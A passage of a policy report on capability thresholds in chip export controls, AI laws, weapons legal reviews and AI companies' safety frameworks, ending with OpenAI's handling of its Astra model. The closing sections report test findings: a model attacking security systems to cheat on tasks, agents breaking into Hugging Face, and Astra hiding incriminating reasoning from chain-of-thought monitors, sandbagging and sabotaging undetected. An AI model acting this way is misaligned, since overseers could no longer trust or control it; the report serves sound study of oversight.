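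Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of this generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and then stopped. Its interim chief executive gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent (Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)). As of December 2026, the United States still bans sales of its most advanced chips to China and permits sales of the H200 case by case, but Nvidia, the main seller, is not shipping it.

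Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced new restrictions on this in November (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies from China, Russia and some other countries must identify their end users, and that chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face extra licensing. Restrictions on access therefore tightened in the same year that restrictions on sales loosened.

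By a rough calculation, the licences could shorten a frontier training run by months. An H200 running at 40 percent of its peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second. A company with 100,000 of them could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the level that American laws treat as the frontier, in about 29 days. With 100,000 H20s, the same run would take more than six months.

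Supporters of the licences argue that China will otherwise build its own chip industry, and that it is better for Chinese developers to depend on American chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C, which was on sale in 2025, has about three-quarters of the H200's processing score. But a fast Chinese chip makes the American limit pointless only if China can get it in large numbers, as anyone could get desktop chips in 2000. China could not make or buy nearly as many H200-class chips as its companies wanted, so each licensed sale added to its supply.

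The 2023 amendment was a sound update because it closed a gap and strengthened the restraint. The January 2026 change is better described as erosion. It weakened the restraint before the market had made it pointless, although the Chinese government's restrictions kept the practical effect small for most of the year.

### The threshold that could move by itself

In its last days, the Biden administration extended export controls from chips to AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, warned that advanced models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons and support cyberattacks. From 15 May 2025, companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of any closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations or more. Companies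 based in the United States and 17 allied countries and territories would have been exempt if they met security conditions.

The threshold could rise without any official decision. The rule exempted closed models trained with fewer operations than the largest model whose weights were already public. If *C* is the number of operations used to train that open model, the line stood at

max(10<sup>26</sup>, *C*).

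Meta's Llama 3.1, one of the largest open models at the time, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens (pieces of text). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so *C* was about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> and the threshold stayed at 10<sup>26</sup>. If someone had then released an open model trained with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold would have tripled that day. The bureau did not believe any existing model met the criteria, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025).

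The clause indexed controls on AI models in the way once suggested for supercomputers. There is little point in restricting a model when rivals can download a better one. The clause also avoided the six-month waits that had delayed changes to the computer limits. But any developer, including a Chinese one, could have loosened American export controls by publishing a large model.

The index was also based on training compute instead of ability. A huge but mediocre open model would have released far more capable closed models from control. An efficient open model that matched the best closed ones with little training compute would have made the control pointless without changing the threshold. Exporters would also have needed to know how much compute a foreign developer had used. They could classify their own models using official guidance or ask the bureau to do it.

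The clause never operated. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply with the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, according to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025). The administration said the rule burdened companies and offended the countries it had placed in a second tier for chip purchases. The moving threshold had little to do with the decision. Part of the rule, including eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, still appeared in the online federal code in August 2026.

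### Who can change the number?

Three laws now use training compute to decide which developers of general-purpose models have extra duties.

| Law | Threshold | Main consequence | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10<sup>25</sup> operations | The law presumes systemic risk, so the developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents | The European Commission, by a "delegated act" that Parliament or the member states' Council can block |
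| California's SB 53 | More than 10<sup>26</sup>, counting later fine-tuning | Developers must publish information about new models. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework | The state legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a framework and report incidents within 72 hours | The state legislature |

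The European procedure is the quickest on paper. Under the act, the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object, and the change takes effect if neither does. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses none.

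California's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature update the law's definitions. The department must assess each year whether they still fit, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027.

New York changed its law before it took effect. Under the bill that legislators passed in June 2025, a model was covered only if its computing also cost more than $100 million, with a lower figure for models trained on a larger model's output. Amendments agreed with the governor in December 2025 and passed in 2026 brought the definitions close to California's. In Europe, the AI Act amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 dealt mainly with other duties and left the 10<sup>25</sup> figure unchanged.

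### What better algorithms do to 10<sup>26</sup>

The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. If a result takes *C*<sub>0</sub> operations today and the halving time is *h* months, then after *t* months it takes

*C* = *C*<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup>.

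The 10<sup>26</sup> figure entered American policy in an executive order of October 2023. Three years later, by this formula, a developer could match a model at that threshold with far less compute:

| Halving time | Operations needed in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| 5 months | 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| 8 months | 4.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 14 months | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

The European threshold is ten times lower than the order's. On the central estimate, the compute needed to train a model as capable as those the order was meant to cover would have fallen below even that threshold in early 2026, about 27 months after the order.

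These figures need some caution because they extend a trend fitted to models released up to 2023, and they measure how well a model predicts text, which may not track its usefulness to someone making a weapon. They also leave out newer ways to improve a finished model. Bengio and colleagues report that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including letting a model use more computing power to work through a problem before it answers. Laws that count fine-tuning cover some of these techniques, but the computing a model uses when it answers is not training, so it does not count towards the threshold.

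Cheaper computing makes the threshold harder to correct, because each year more developers can afford 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Raising the threshold to spare small developers would exempt more of the capable models, and lowering it to cover efficient models would also cover many harmless ones.

### Why lawmakers still count operations

Lawmakers keep using compute because developers can calculate it before training a model, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities. Once a developer has chosen the model's size and the amount of data, it can multiply them, as in the Llama example, and know months ahead whether the model will cross a threshold. Compute also requires expensive chips that are hard to hide, which is one reason several proposed treaties would cap it.

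Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts these advantages but calls compute "a screen, not a definition of risk". It proposes using a threshold to decide which models to examine more closely, then relying on tests for dangerous abilities, checks for important changes after training, and a power to update the criteria.

The European law comes closest to this, because the Commission can override the threshold in either direction. This reduces the harm from a stale threshold, but only if the Commission knows of an efficient model that falls below it and is willing to designate that model. In California and New York, a developer that stays below 10<sup>26</sup> operations has no duties under the state laws, however capable its model is.

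### A ban without a threshold

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order barred foreigners from using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026). Anthropic restored both models on 1 July.

The department had no published capability level to apply and did not base its decision on a formal test or agreed threshold. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" and said the apparent cause was Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards.

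The legal basis was also weak. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner, even inside the United States, as an export to that person's country. But a model's answers do not exist until someone asks for them, and the Harvard Law Review notes that the department's own export bureau has said such "potential access" does not count. The government could in principle have classified the models themselves as controlled items, but it had abandoned the category for model weights along with the AI Diffusion Rule.

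Keeping that rule might not have helped much. It controlled copies of the weights, whereas the June order concerned people using a model over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) expressly allowed approved data centres to provide such access.

An executive order earlier in June had taken a milder approach, setting up a voluntary framework for developers to share frontier models with the government before release. Just Security notes that the order disclaimed any mandatory licensing, and argues that courts would quickly block a permit system that had no basis in statute. Even without mandatory licensing, OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under government pressure, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

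In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary in name only. In October an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, also described the result as a de facto licensing system and listed many questions the government had not answered.

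Discretion lets officials act on new evidence, such as a newly discovered jailbreak that a compute threshold would not have detected, without waiting for a legislature to revise a number. Nvidia also designed chips around the published limits, which would be harder to do with a secret standard. But a developer that does not know the standard cannot prepare safeguards in advance, which is the main purpose of a capability-triggered commitment. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the government is applying the same standard to every company. Transformer raised this doubt about the June order because the administration was already in conflict with Anthropic.

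## Do legal reviews of new weapons restrain them?

The American officials who ordered Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026 applied no published standard. Military lawyers who review new weapons also work case by case and mostly in secret, but the law they apply is public. They can begin a review while the weapon is still a design, when changing it is cheap. Their influence is hard to measure because governments rarely disclose which weapons their lawyers rejected. In the best-documented case, American military lawyers approved lasers that could blind people, and stopping those weapons took a change of policy and an international ban.

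### What Article 36 requires

In 1977 governments added a protocol to the Geneva Conventions, the main treaties protecting the victims of war. Under Article 36 of that protocol, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, or a new "means or method of warfare", must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

A step in a project therefore triggers the review, regardless of the weapon's power. Buchan (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that a review can be light at the study stage and should become more intensive during development. A state that buys a weapon must conduct its own review, even if the seller has done one. An upgraded weapon counts as new if the upgrade changes it materially. For example, software that guards a military network needs another review if engineers modify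 it to pursue attackers into their own networks, but a drone that has only been made lighter does not.

The reviewer works through three questions:

1. Does a treaty or custom that binds the state specifically ban this weapon?
2. If not, do the general rules of war forbid it, for instance because it causes needless suffering or because nobody can aim it at a military target?
3. If it is lawful, does the law limit where or how soldiers may use it?

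Reviewers consider a weapon's expected use, not every possible misuse. Since most weapons are lawful in some circumstances, reviewers usually approve them with conditions. Buchan imagines a robotic vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that reliably tells soldiers from civilians at low speed in good weather, but not at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer could approve it and give commanders a checklist of conditions for using it.

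AI makes each step harder. Developers can't always explain why a system behaves as it does, so good test results may not carry over to a new battlefield. A system that keeps learning may also stop resembling the one the lawyers examined. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service, while Buchan argues that only a material change requires a new review. Under Buchan's standard, how often a weapon that retrains every week is reviewed would depend on who decides which changes are material.

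Software that only recommends targets may also escape legal review. Buchan counts Israel's Lavender, which marks suspected militants for human analysts to consider, as a means of warfare because it feeds directly into targeting. But American policy requires reviews only of weapons and weapon systems, so similar American software could go unreviewed if officials did not class it as part of a weapon.

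No outside body checks the result of a state's review. The campaign group Article 36 (2016), named after the provision, points out that states have no agreed standards for reviews and need not share the results. The International Committee of the Red Cross says in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* that other parties can ask about a state's procedures.

### Who conducts reviews, and what have they changed?

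In October 2016 the ICRC knew of 15 to 20 states that conducted their own reviews, out of 174 parties to the protocol. Many others relied on information from manufacturers or on other countries' reviews. Buchan, writing in 2026, still gives the number as fewer than 20, a figure from 2019. Even 20 states would be only about 11 percent of those with the duty, though some states may conduct reviews without announcing them. In *International Law and Weapons Review*, Jevglevskaja describes implementation as poor. The United States and Israel conduct reviews although neither is a party to the protocol. The American policy dates from 1974, three years before Article 36.

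The most detailed public account comes from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which sent a questionnaire to governments. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews*, describe nine national systems. Seven of them show how much the reviewers' authority varies:

| Country | Who reviews | Does the result bind the armed forces? |
|---|---|---|
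| Belgium | A commission that advises the chief of defence | No, but they usually follow it |
| Germany | A steering group in the defence ministry | Yes, unless overruled |
| Netherlands | A commission that advises the defence minister | Yes, once the minister decides |
| New Zealand | The director of defence legal services | Yes, with no appeal |
| Norway | A committee that advises the chief of defence | No, but it carries significant weight |
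| Sweden | An independent delegation of experts | No, and the agency that asked can appeal to the government |
| United States | An authorised lawyer in the service buying the weapon | The lawyer gives an opinion and cannot impose conditions alone |

The compendium does not name a weapon that a review stopped, but it does contain evidence of smaller effects. The Dutch commission has approved very few weapons without conditions, and in 2015 it extensively modified one of its earlier opinions. Belgian reviewers used the Royal Military Academy's studies of how non-lethal projectiles affect the body, and recommended guidelines for users, including safe firing distances. German officials said that law alone could settle only a few cases, such as that of an absolutely banned weapon.

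Dutch practice also helps explain why refusals are hard to find. The commission signals a negative decision early so that the armed service can withdraw its request or propose a different weapon. Suppose a commission received 100 requests and warned that ten would fail, and the services withdrew all ten. Its record would show 90 approvals and no refusals, the same as if it had received 90 requests and objected to none.

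### A review triggered by autonomy

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012, is closer to a capability-triggered commitment. Its trigger is a weapon's ability to select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that, under the 2012 text, the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff all had to approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. This policy review was in addition to the ordinary legal review.

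The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it does not fix what level is appropriate. The 2012 text also exempted three groups of weapons from senior approval:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a human has selected, including missiles that home in on them after launch
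- defences under human supervision that protect crewed bases, ships and vehicles from sudden or massed attacks, provided that they do not select people as targets
- systems that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming

The first exemption leaves the most room for argument. If an operator sends a missile to find and hit any warship of a certain type in a wide area, either the operator or the missile could be said to have selected the target. An official who wanted to avoid the senior review would have a reason to say the operator did.

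The deputy secretary of defence could also waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. Such a need is most likely in a war, when commanders would also be most eager to use an autonomous weapon that nobody had fully examined.

The original directive was to expire on 21 November 2022, ten years after it took effect, unless the department reissued or cancelled it. The department reissued it about nine weeks later, on 25 January 2023, and did not treat the policy as having lapsed. The new version kept the trigger and the two rounds of approval, though it changed some of the officials involved. It also set up a working group to support the reviews and required AI in weapons to follow the department's ethical principles. But it added an exemption for supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against incoming weapons and other equipment.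 That exemption will cover more weapons as uncrewed vehicles become more common.

The department has not published a list of the weapons it has approved, refused or exempted. In the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress required periodic reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, so legislators may learn more than the public. Nobody outside the government can say with confidence whether the directive's trigger still works, has weakened or has never operated.

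In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for any lawful purpose. The dispute raised the question of who should set such limits. The directive did little to address the company's concern, because it allows such weapons once the right officials approve them, and the department can rewrite it without anyone else's approval.

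### The laser that passed its review

On 29 September 1988 an American military lawyer signed a memorandum (reprinted in ICRC's *United States, Memorandum of Law*) concluding that using lasers against people was lawful because it would not cause unnecessary suffering compared with the other ways a soldier might be wounded. According to a letter in Military & Aerospace Electronics, *Dont hinder development of laser countermeasures*, the navy's and air force's lawyers agreed, and the opinion became the American position.

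The comparison between blinding and killing decided the outcome, because if the law already lets soldiers kill an enemy, it is hard to explain why they may not blind him. Opponents, including the ICRC, regarded deliberate blinding as a distinct cruelty because the injury lasts for life. The general rule against unnecessary suffering did not settle the matter, and the reviewers chose the interpretation that allowed their own country to proceed.

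By 1995 the weapons were close to production. The campaign group Human Rights Watch identified ten American laser programmes, and Inter Press Service reported that five existed as prototypes. It also listed Britain, China, France, Germany, Israel, Russia and Ukraine as doing research. The most advanced American weapon was the army's Laser Countermeasure System. According to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, Human Rights Watch obtained a 1994 army legal review showing that the system could burn out retinas at up to 3,000 feet. A freedom of information request had made the review public, so it restrained the weapon indirectly by giving opponents evidence.

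The American position then changed within weeks. On 1 September 1995 Defense Secretary William Perry prohibited the use of lasers designed to blind people permanently and supported negotiations for a ban. A month later the Pentagon cancelled the army's weapon, on which it had spent $23 million and planned to spend $17 million more, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out*. A spokesman said that the weapon had little value and that its backpack was so heavy that a soldier could carry nothing else. On 13 October a conference in Vienna adopted the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons (Doswald-Beck 1996, *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*).

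The drafters kept the ban narrow. It covers lasers "specifically designed" to permanently blind people who are using the naked eye or ordinary glasses or contact lenses, even if that is only one of the weapon's combat functions. Permanent blindness means an incurable loss of sight to below 20/200 with both eyes. A person with 20/200 vision has to be 20 feet away to read what others can read at 200. The protocol prohibits using or transferring these weapons, but not developing them. It also permits blinding that is a side effect of lawful laser use, for instance against a tank's optical equipment.

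A limit on laser power would have been easier to measure but would have matched the danger poorly, because the harm depends on distance. Once a laser beam has spread well beyond its original width, its intensity falls with the square of the distance. A laser that briefly dazzles someone at 1,000 metres would be roughly 100 times as intense at 100 metres and could blind them. The drafters therefore relied on the designer's purpose, which outsiders can't measure.

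Human Rights Watch (1998) reported that the Pentagon had cancelled several blinding laser programmes since 1995, but called the difference between dazzling and blinding lasers "disconcertingly unclear". A 2014 report relayed by Gizmodo described continuing military research on how lasers affect the eye. StrategyPage's *Laws Of Laser* (2020), a weak source, claims that lasers on Chinese warships can blind people permanently in some conditions. Even if true, this would not prove a violation, since a laser designed to dazzle could also blind people permanently at short range.

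Most assessments are nevertheless favourable. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* judges the ban a success so far, and *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the American think tank CNAS, says it has worked remarkably well. CNAS attributes this partly to the ban's narrow wording, which still lets armies use dazzlers to disable an enemy temporarily. The weapon was also new enough that no army depended on it. The ban has held as far as the public evidence shows, but armies gave up little, because they had a substitute and, in the American case, had found the weapon clumsy.

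### Reviews by conference

Some treaties have the parties themselves review new technology at a conference every few years. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 requires its review conference to take account of "any new scientific and technological developments" relevant to the treaty. The parties have generally held these conferences about every five years since 1980.

This duty does not require delegates to tighten anything if they find that a new technique makes weapons easier to produce, and any decision they make needs consensus. The convention needs little updating, because it bans germs and toxins of any origin in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. Successive conferences have confirmed that this ban covers newer techniques such as genetic engineering. Detecting violations is harder, because the treaty has no inspectorate. In 2022 the parties set up a working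 group to consider, among other things, a permanent way to review science, but its members had not agreed on one by the end of 2024.

The blinding laser protocol came out of a conference of this kind, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons under the same convention in Geneva since 2014. ICRC (2026) urged them to start negotiating a protocol in 2026, warning that the risks would be much harder to contain once armies widely deployed the weapons.

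Before the review conference of November 2026, seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty and a draft protocol in 2027, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). A Peruvian diplomat who was to chair one of the conference's committees instead suggested 15 days in each of the next two years, with a draft by 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject. Midway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

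But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), relaying a report in the Guardian, says that an all-night session ending on 21 November failed to overcome Russian objections. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) also reports that the delegates could not agree to negotiate a binding ban. They settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" a text that may not be binding. The experts will keep drafting it until 2028 and recommend whether it should have legal force, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

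The 1995 conference succeeded under the same consensus rule, so the rule alone does not explain why this one failed. In 1995 the United States had just dropped its objections to banning a weapon it thought of little use. Autonomous weapons look far more valuable, and armies would have a harder time finding an equally good substitute if they were banned. Lamberth and Scharre add that states give up weapons more easily before they have built them into their forces. By that reasoning, two more years of drafting could make a strict rule less likely.

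### Do reviews shape weapons or approve them?

Supporters say that reviews work early and out of sight, and the way weapons programmes operate offers some evidence for this. Swiss lawyers begin their reviews when officials draft a weapon's specifications, and Norwegian lawyers usually begin at the concept stage. In a checklist, FMV, the Swedish agency that buys military equipment, tells project teams to report each weapon project to the reviewers early. Engineers who know that lawyers will examine a design have a reason to leave out features the lawyers would reject. Buchan notes that some states also consider where the law is heading, probably to avoid paying for a weapon they may soon have to give up.

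Critics answer that reviews mainly give legal approval to a government's plans. The UK government (2016) says its reviews assure commanders, soldiers, politicians, the public and allies that British weapons are lawful. That purpose is reasonable, but it also makes approval useful to those who want the weapon. The campaign group Article 36 welcomes better reviews but opposes relying on them instead of new rules on autonomous weapons, because national reviewers could approve technologies that most people would find unacceptable.

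The laser case supports the critics, though less decisively than it seems to. Legal approval did not make the Pentagon build the weapon, and the lawyers may have read the law of 1988 correctly, since their task was to apply existing rules and none specifically banned blinding lasers. A reviewer in a state bound by the 1995 protocol would have to reject the same design. The case is also unusually visible because campaigners obtained the file, whereas a design that an engineer dropped on a lawyer's private advice would leave no public trace.

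Reviews therefore seem to restrain weapons most where the law is already specific, and to affect how armies use a weapon more often than whether they build it. That makes them a poor substitute for the rules under discussion in Geneva. Without a specific rule on autonomous weapons, reviewers have to apply general principles, which in 1988 were loose enough for them to approve a blinding laser. AI companies' own pre-release assessments of their models have a weaker basis, since the companies largely write the standards they apply.

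Governments could settle part of this argument without exposing secrets by publishing, each year, how many review requests were refused, approved with conditions or withdrawn, and how many designs changed after legal advice. A steady number of withdrawals and changes would support the claim that reviews have a quiet influence. If nearly every request passed unchanged, that claim would be much harder to believe.

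## What did AI companies do when their models reached a threshold?

Unlike most governments that review new weapons, AI companies often announce their conclusions about new models, so there is a public record of how they responded to thresholds. Between May 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI repeatedly applied stronger safeguards to models that had reached a threshold or might have. The fullest test was Astra, an OpenAI model that could break into well-defended computer systems without human help. OpenAI paused part of its work on Astra in August 2026 and released the model 27 days after its first public warning.

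### How the frameworks work

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in 2025, paired capability thresholds with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). All its models had the basic set, ASL-2. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic also had to apply ASL-3 if it had not determined that a model was "sufficiently far below" that threshold.

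OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it significantly worsens an existing route to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases such a model. A model reaches Critical if it opens a new route to such harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention".

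Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". It sets an alert threshold below each one, meant to leave time to prepare. One level in its 2025 framework covered a model that could cut the cost of high-impact cyberattacks by a factor of ten or more.

At OpenAI, a decision passes through four steps:

1. Staff run automated tests, each with a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a threshold. They use a version of the model that rarely refuses, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it.
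2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reads the results and can order deeper tests. It weighs all the evidence, so a score alone does not settle the matter.
3. The group judges whether the planned safeguards reduce the risk enough, and makes a recommendation.
4. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the decision. A committee of the board can review it, and the board can reverse it.

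The company's leadership appoints the group's members and can act without them. No outsider votes at any step. Anthropic's earlier policy also left the final decision to its own executives.

OpenAI's framework also has an escape clause. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards. It must first "rigorously confirm" the facts and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are stricter than those of the 1936 naval treaty, whose parties acted on rumours and a refusal to answer. OpenAI did not cite the clause in its announcements about Astra.

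### Safeguards without a finding

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model with ASL-3 safeguards, although it had not determined whether the model needed them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had prepared the safeguards because it expected a coming model to be more likely to meet the threshold for them. It called the step a precaution and kept the option of removing the safeguards if later tests showed the model was below the threshold. But Anthropic had little choice under its own rule unless it could show that the model was well below the threshold.

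ASL-3 was meant to prevent both misuse and theft. Anthropic added classifiers to prevent misuse. These programs check users' requests and the model's answers, and block a narrow class of information about CBRN weapons. Anthropic aimed them at jailbreaks that would unlock long, detailed help and did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up.

It used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft. One limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. For example, if the weights filled one terabyte and data could leave at only one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy them, and security staff would have that long to notice.

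The trigger worked as written in this case, but the safeguards later proved incomplete. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had previously missed, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written for security specialists. Anthropic then raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, but still considered it low.

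OpenAI's first cases were similar. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level for biology, the company announced stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches that level if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did. In July, OpenAI applied the High safeguards to ChatGPT agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

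OpenAI's models next approached the threshold for cybersecurity. Its best model's score on a set of hacking challenges rose from 27 percent in August 2025 to 76 percent in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. The company warned that coming models might reach High. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity, and it strengthened the safeguards with each later release.

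In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the company's alert threshold for cyberattacks and that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the one for CBRN weapons. Google responded with more testing and, for Deep Think, precautionary safeguards.

None of these companies had to establish that a model had crossed the full threshold before adding safeguards. That avoided a long argument about ambiguous tests, and the companies deserve credit for not using the ambiguity as an excuse to wait. But the safeguards were also affordable. Anthropic said its classifiers added only moderate computing costs, and the companies could still sell the models. These cases are therefore weak evidence of what a company does when a threshold requires it to stop.

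### Astra, from warning to release

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was still in development and was not involved. OpenAI immediately paused work in its research clusters in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, and then decided case by case what could resume. It also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, including some of Astra's. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and its training rewards good results.)

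Astra's own test results arrived in early August. On the night of 6 August, staff concluded that they could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company announced this the next day and paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring everything Astra did with tools.

OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Many smaller pieces of Astra work were also waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical, and released it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

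OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for the finding. Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have leaked into its training data, staff built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in a browser component. During that test Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials run by experts, it broke out of the protected part of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

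These results don't prove that Astra could do the same to "many" critical systems, as the threshold requires, and the framework doesn't define "many." OpenAI chose the more cautious reading and treated the threshold as met, although the vague wording would have allowed it to conclude otherwise.

OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards were good enough. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of requests that used jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That rate would not be enough by itself. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting through, an attacker would have about an even chance of at least one success in eight tries. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why OpenAI also used classifiers, account monitoring and limits on access. At first, only a small group of testers had access to Astra's most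 advanced cybersecurity abilities.

To test whether the model would misbehave without a malicious user, staff gave it very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the monitors depend partly on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Astra controlled that reasoning better than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage. OpenAI judged the remaining risk low enough for release, but one of the safeguards behind that judgment had weakened as the model improved.

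### What the framework required and what OpenAI chose

The framework required only part of the Astra slowdown, although Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* described the slowdown as required. The Hugging Face incident, not the threshold, caused some of the pauses.

| OpenAI's action | Main reason it gave | Did the April 2025 framework require it? |
|---|---|---|
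| Paused frontier models' use of code and internet tools in research, July | The incident | No |
| Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks | The incident | No |
| Announced that Astra might be Critical, 7 August | Transparency | No, since its duty to publish results applied to major releases |
| Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements, 7 August | The threshold | It required safeguards during development, and arguably a full halt |
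| Held its largest training run until 28 August | Both | Unclear, because the run was for future versions of Astra |
| Limited access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities, September | The threshold | It required sufficient safeguards but did not specify this one |

The incident clearly came first. Earlier in the week of the Astra announcement, an OpenAI engineer told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". In its 18 August account, OpenAI gave both the incident and the threshold as reasons for slowing down, while on 1 September it tied the two-week pause to the incident. Without the break-in, the Astra finding would probably have led to a shorter or narrower pause. The hold on the large run also did not delay the public version of Astra, because that run was meant for later versions.

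The hardest question is whether OpenAI met its duty to halt. For a Critical model, the April 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI never halted all work on Astra, and continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls.

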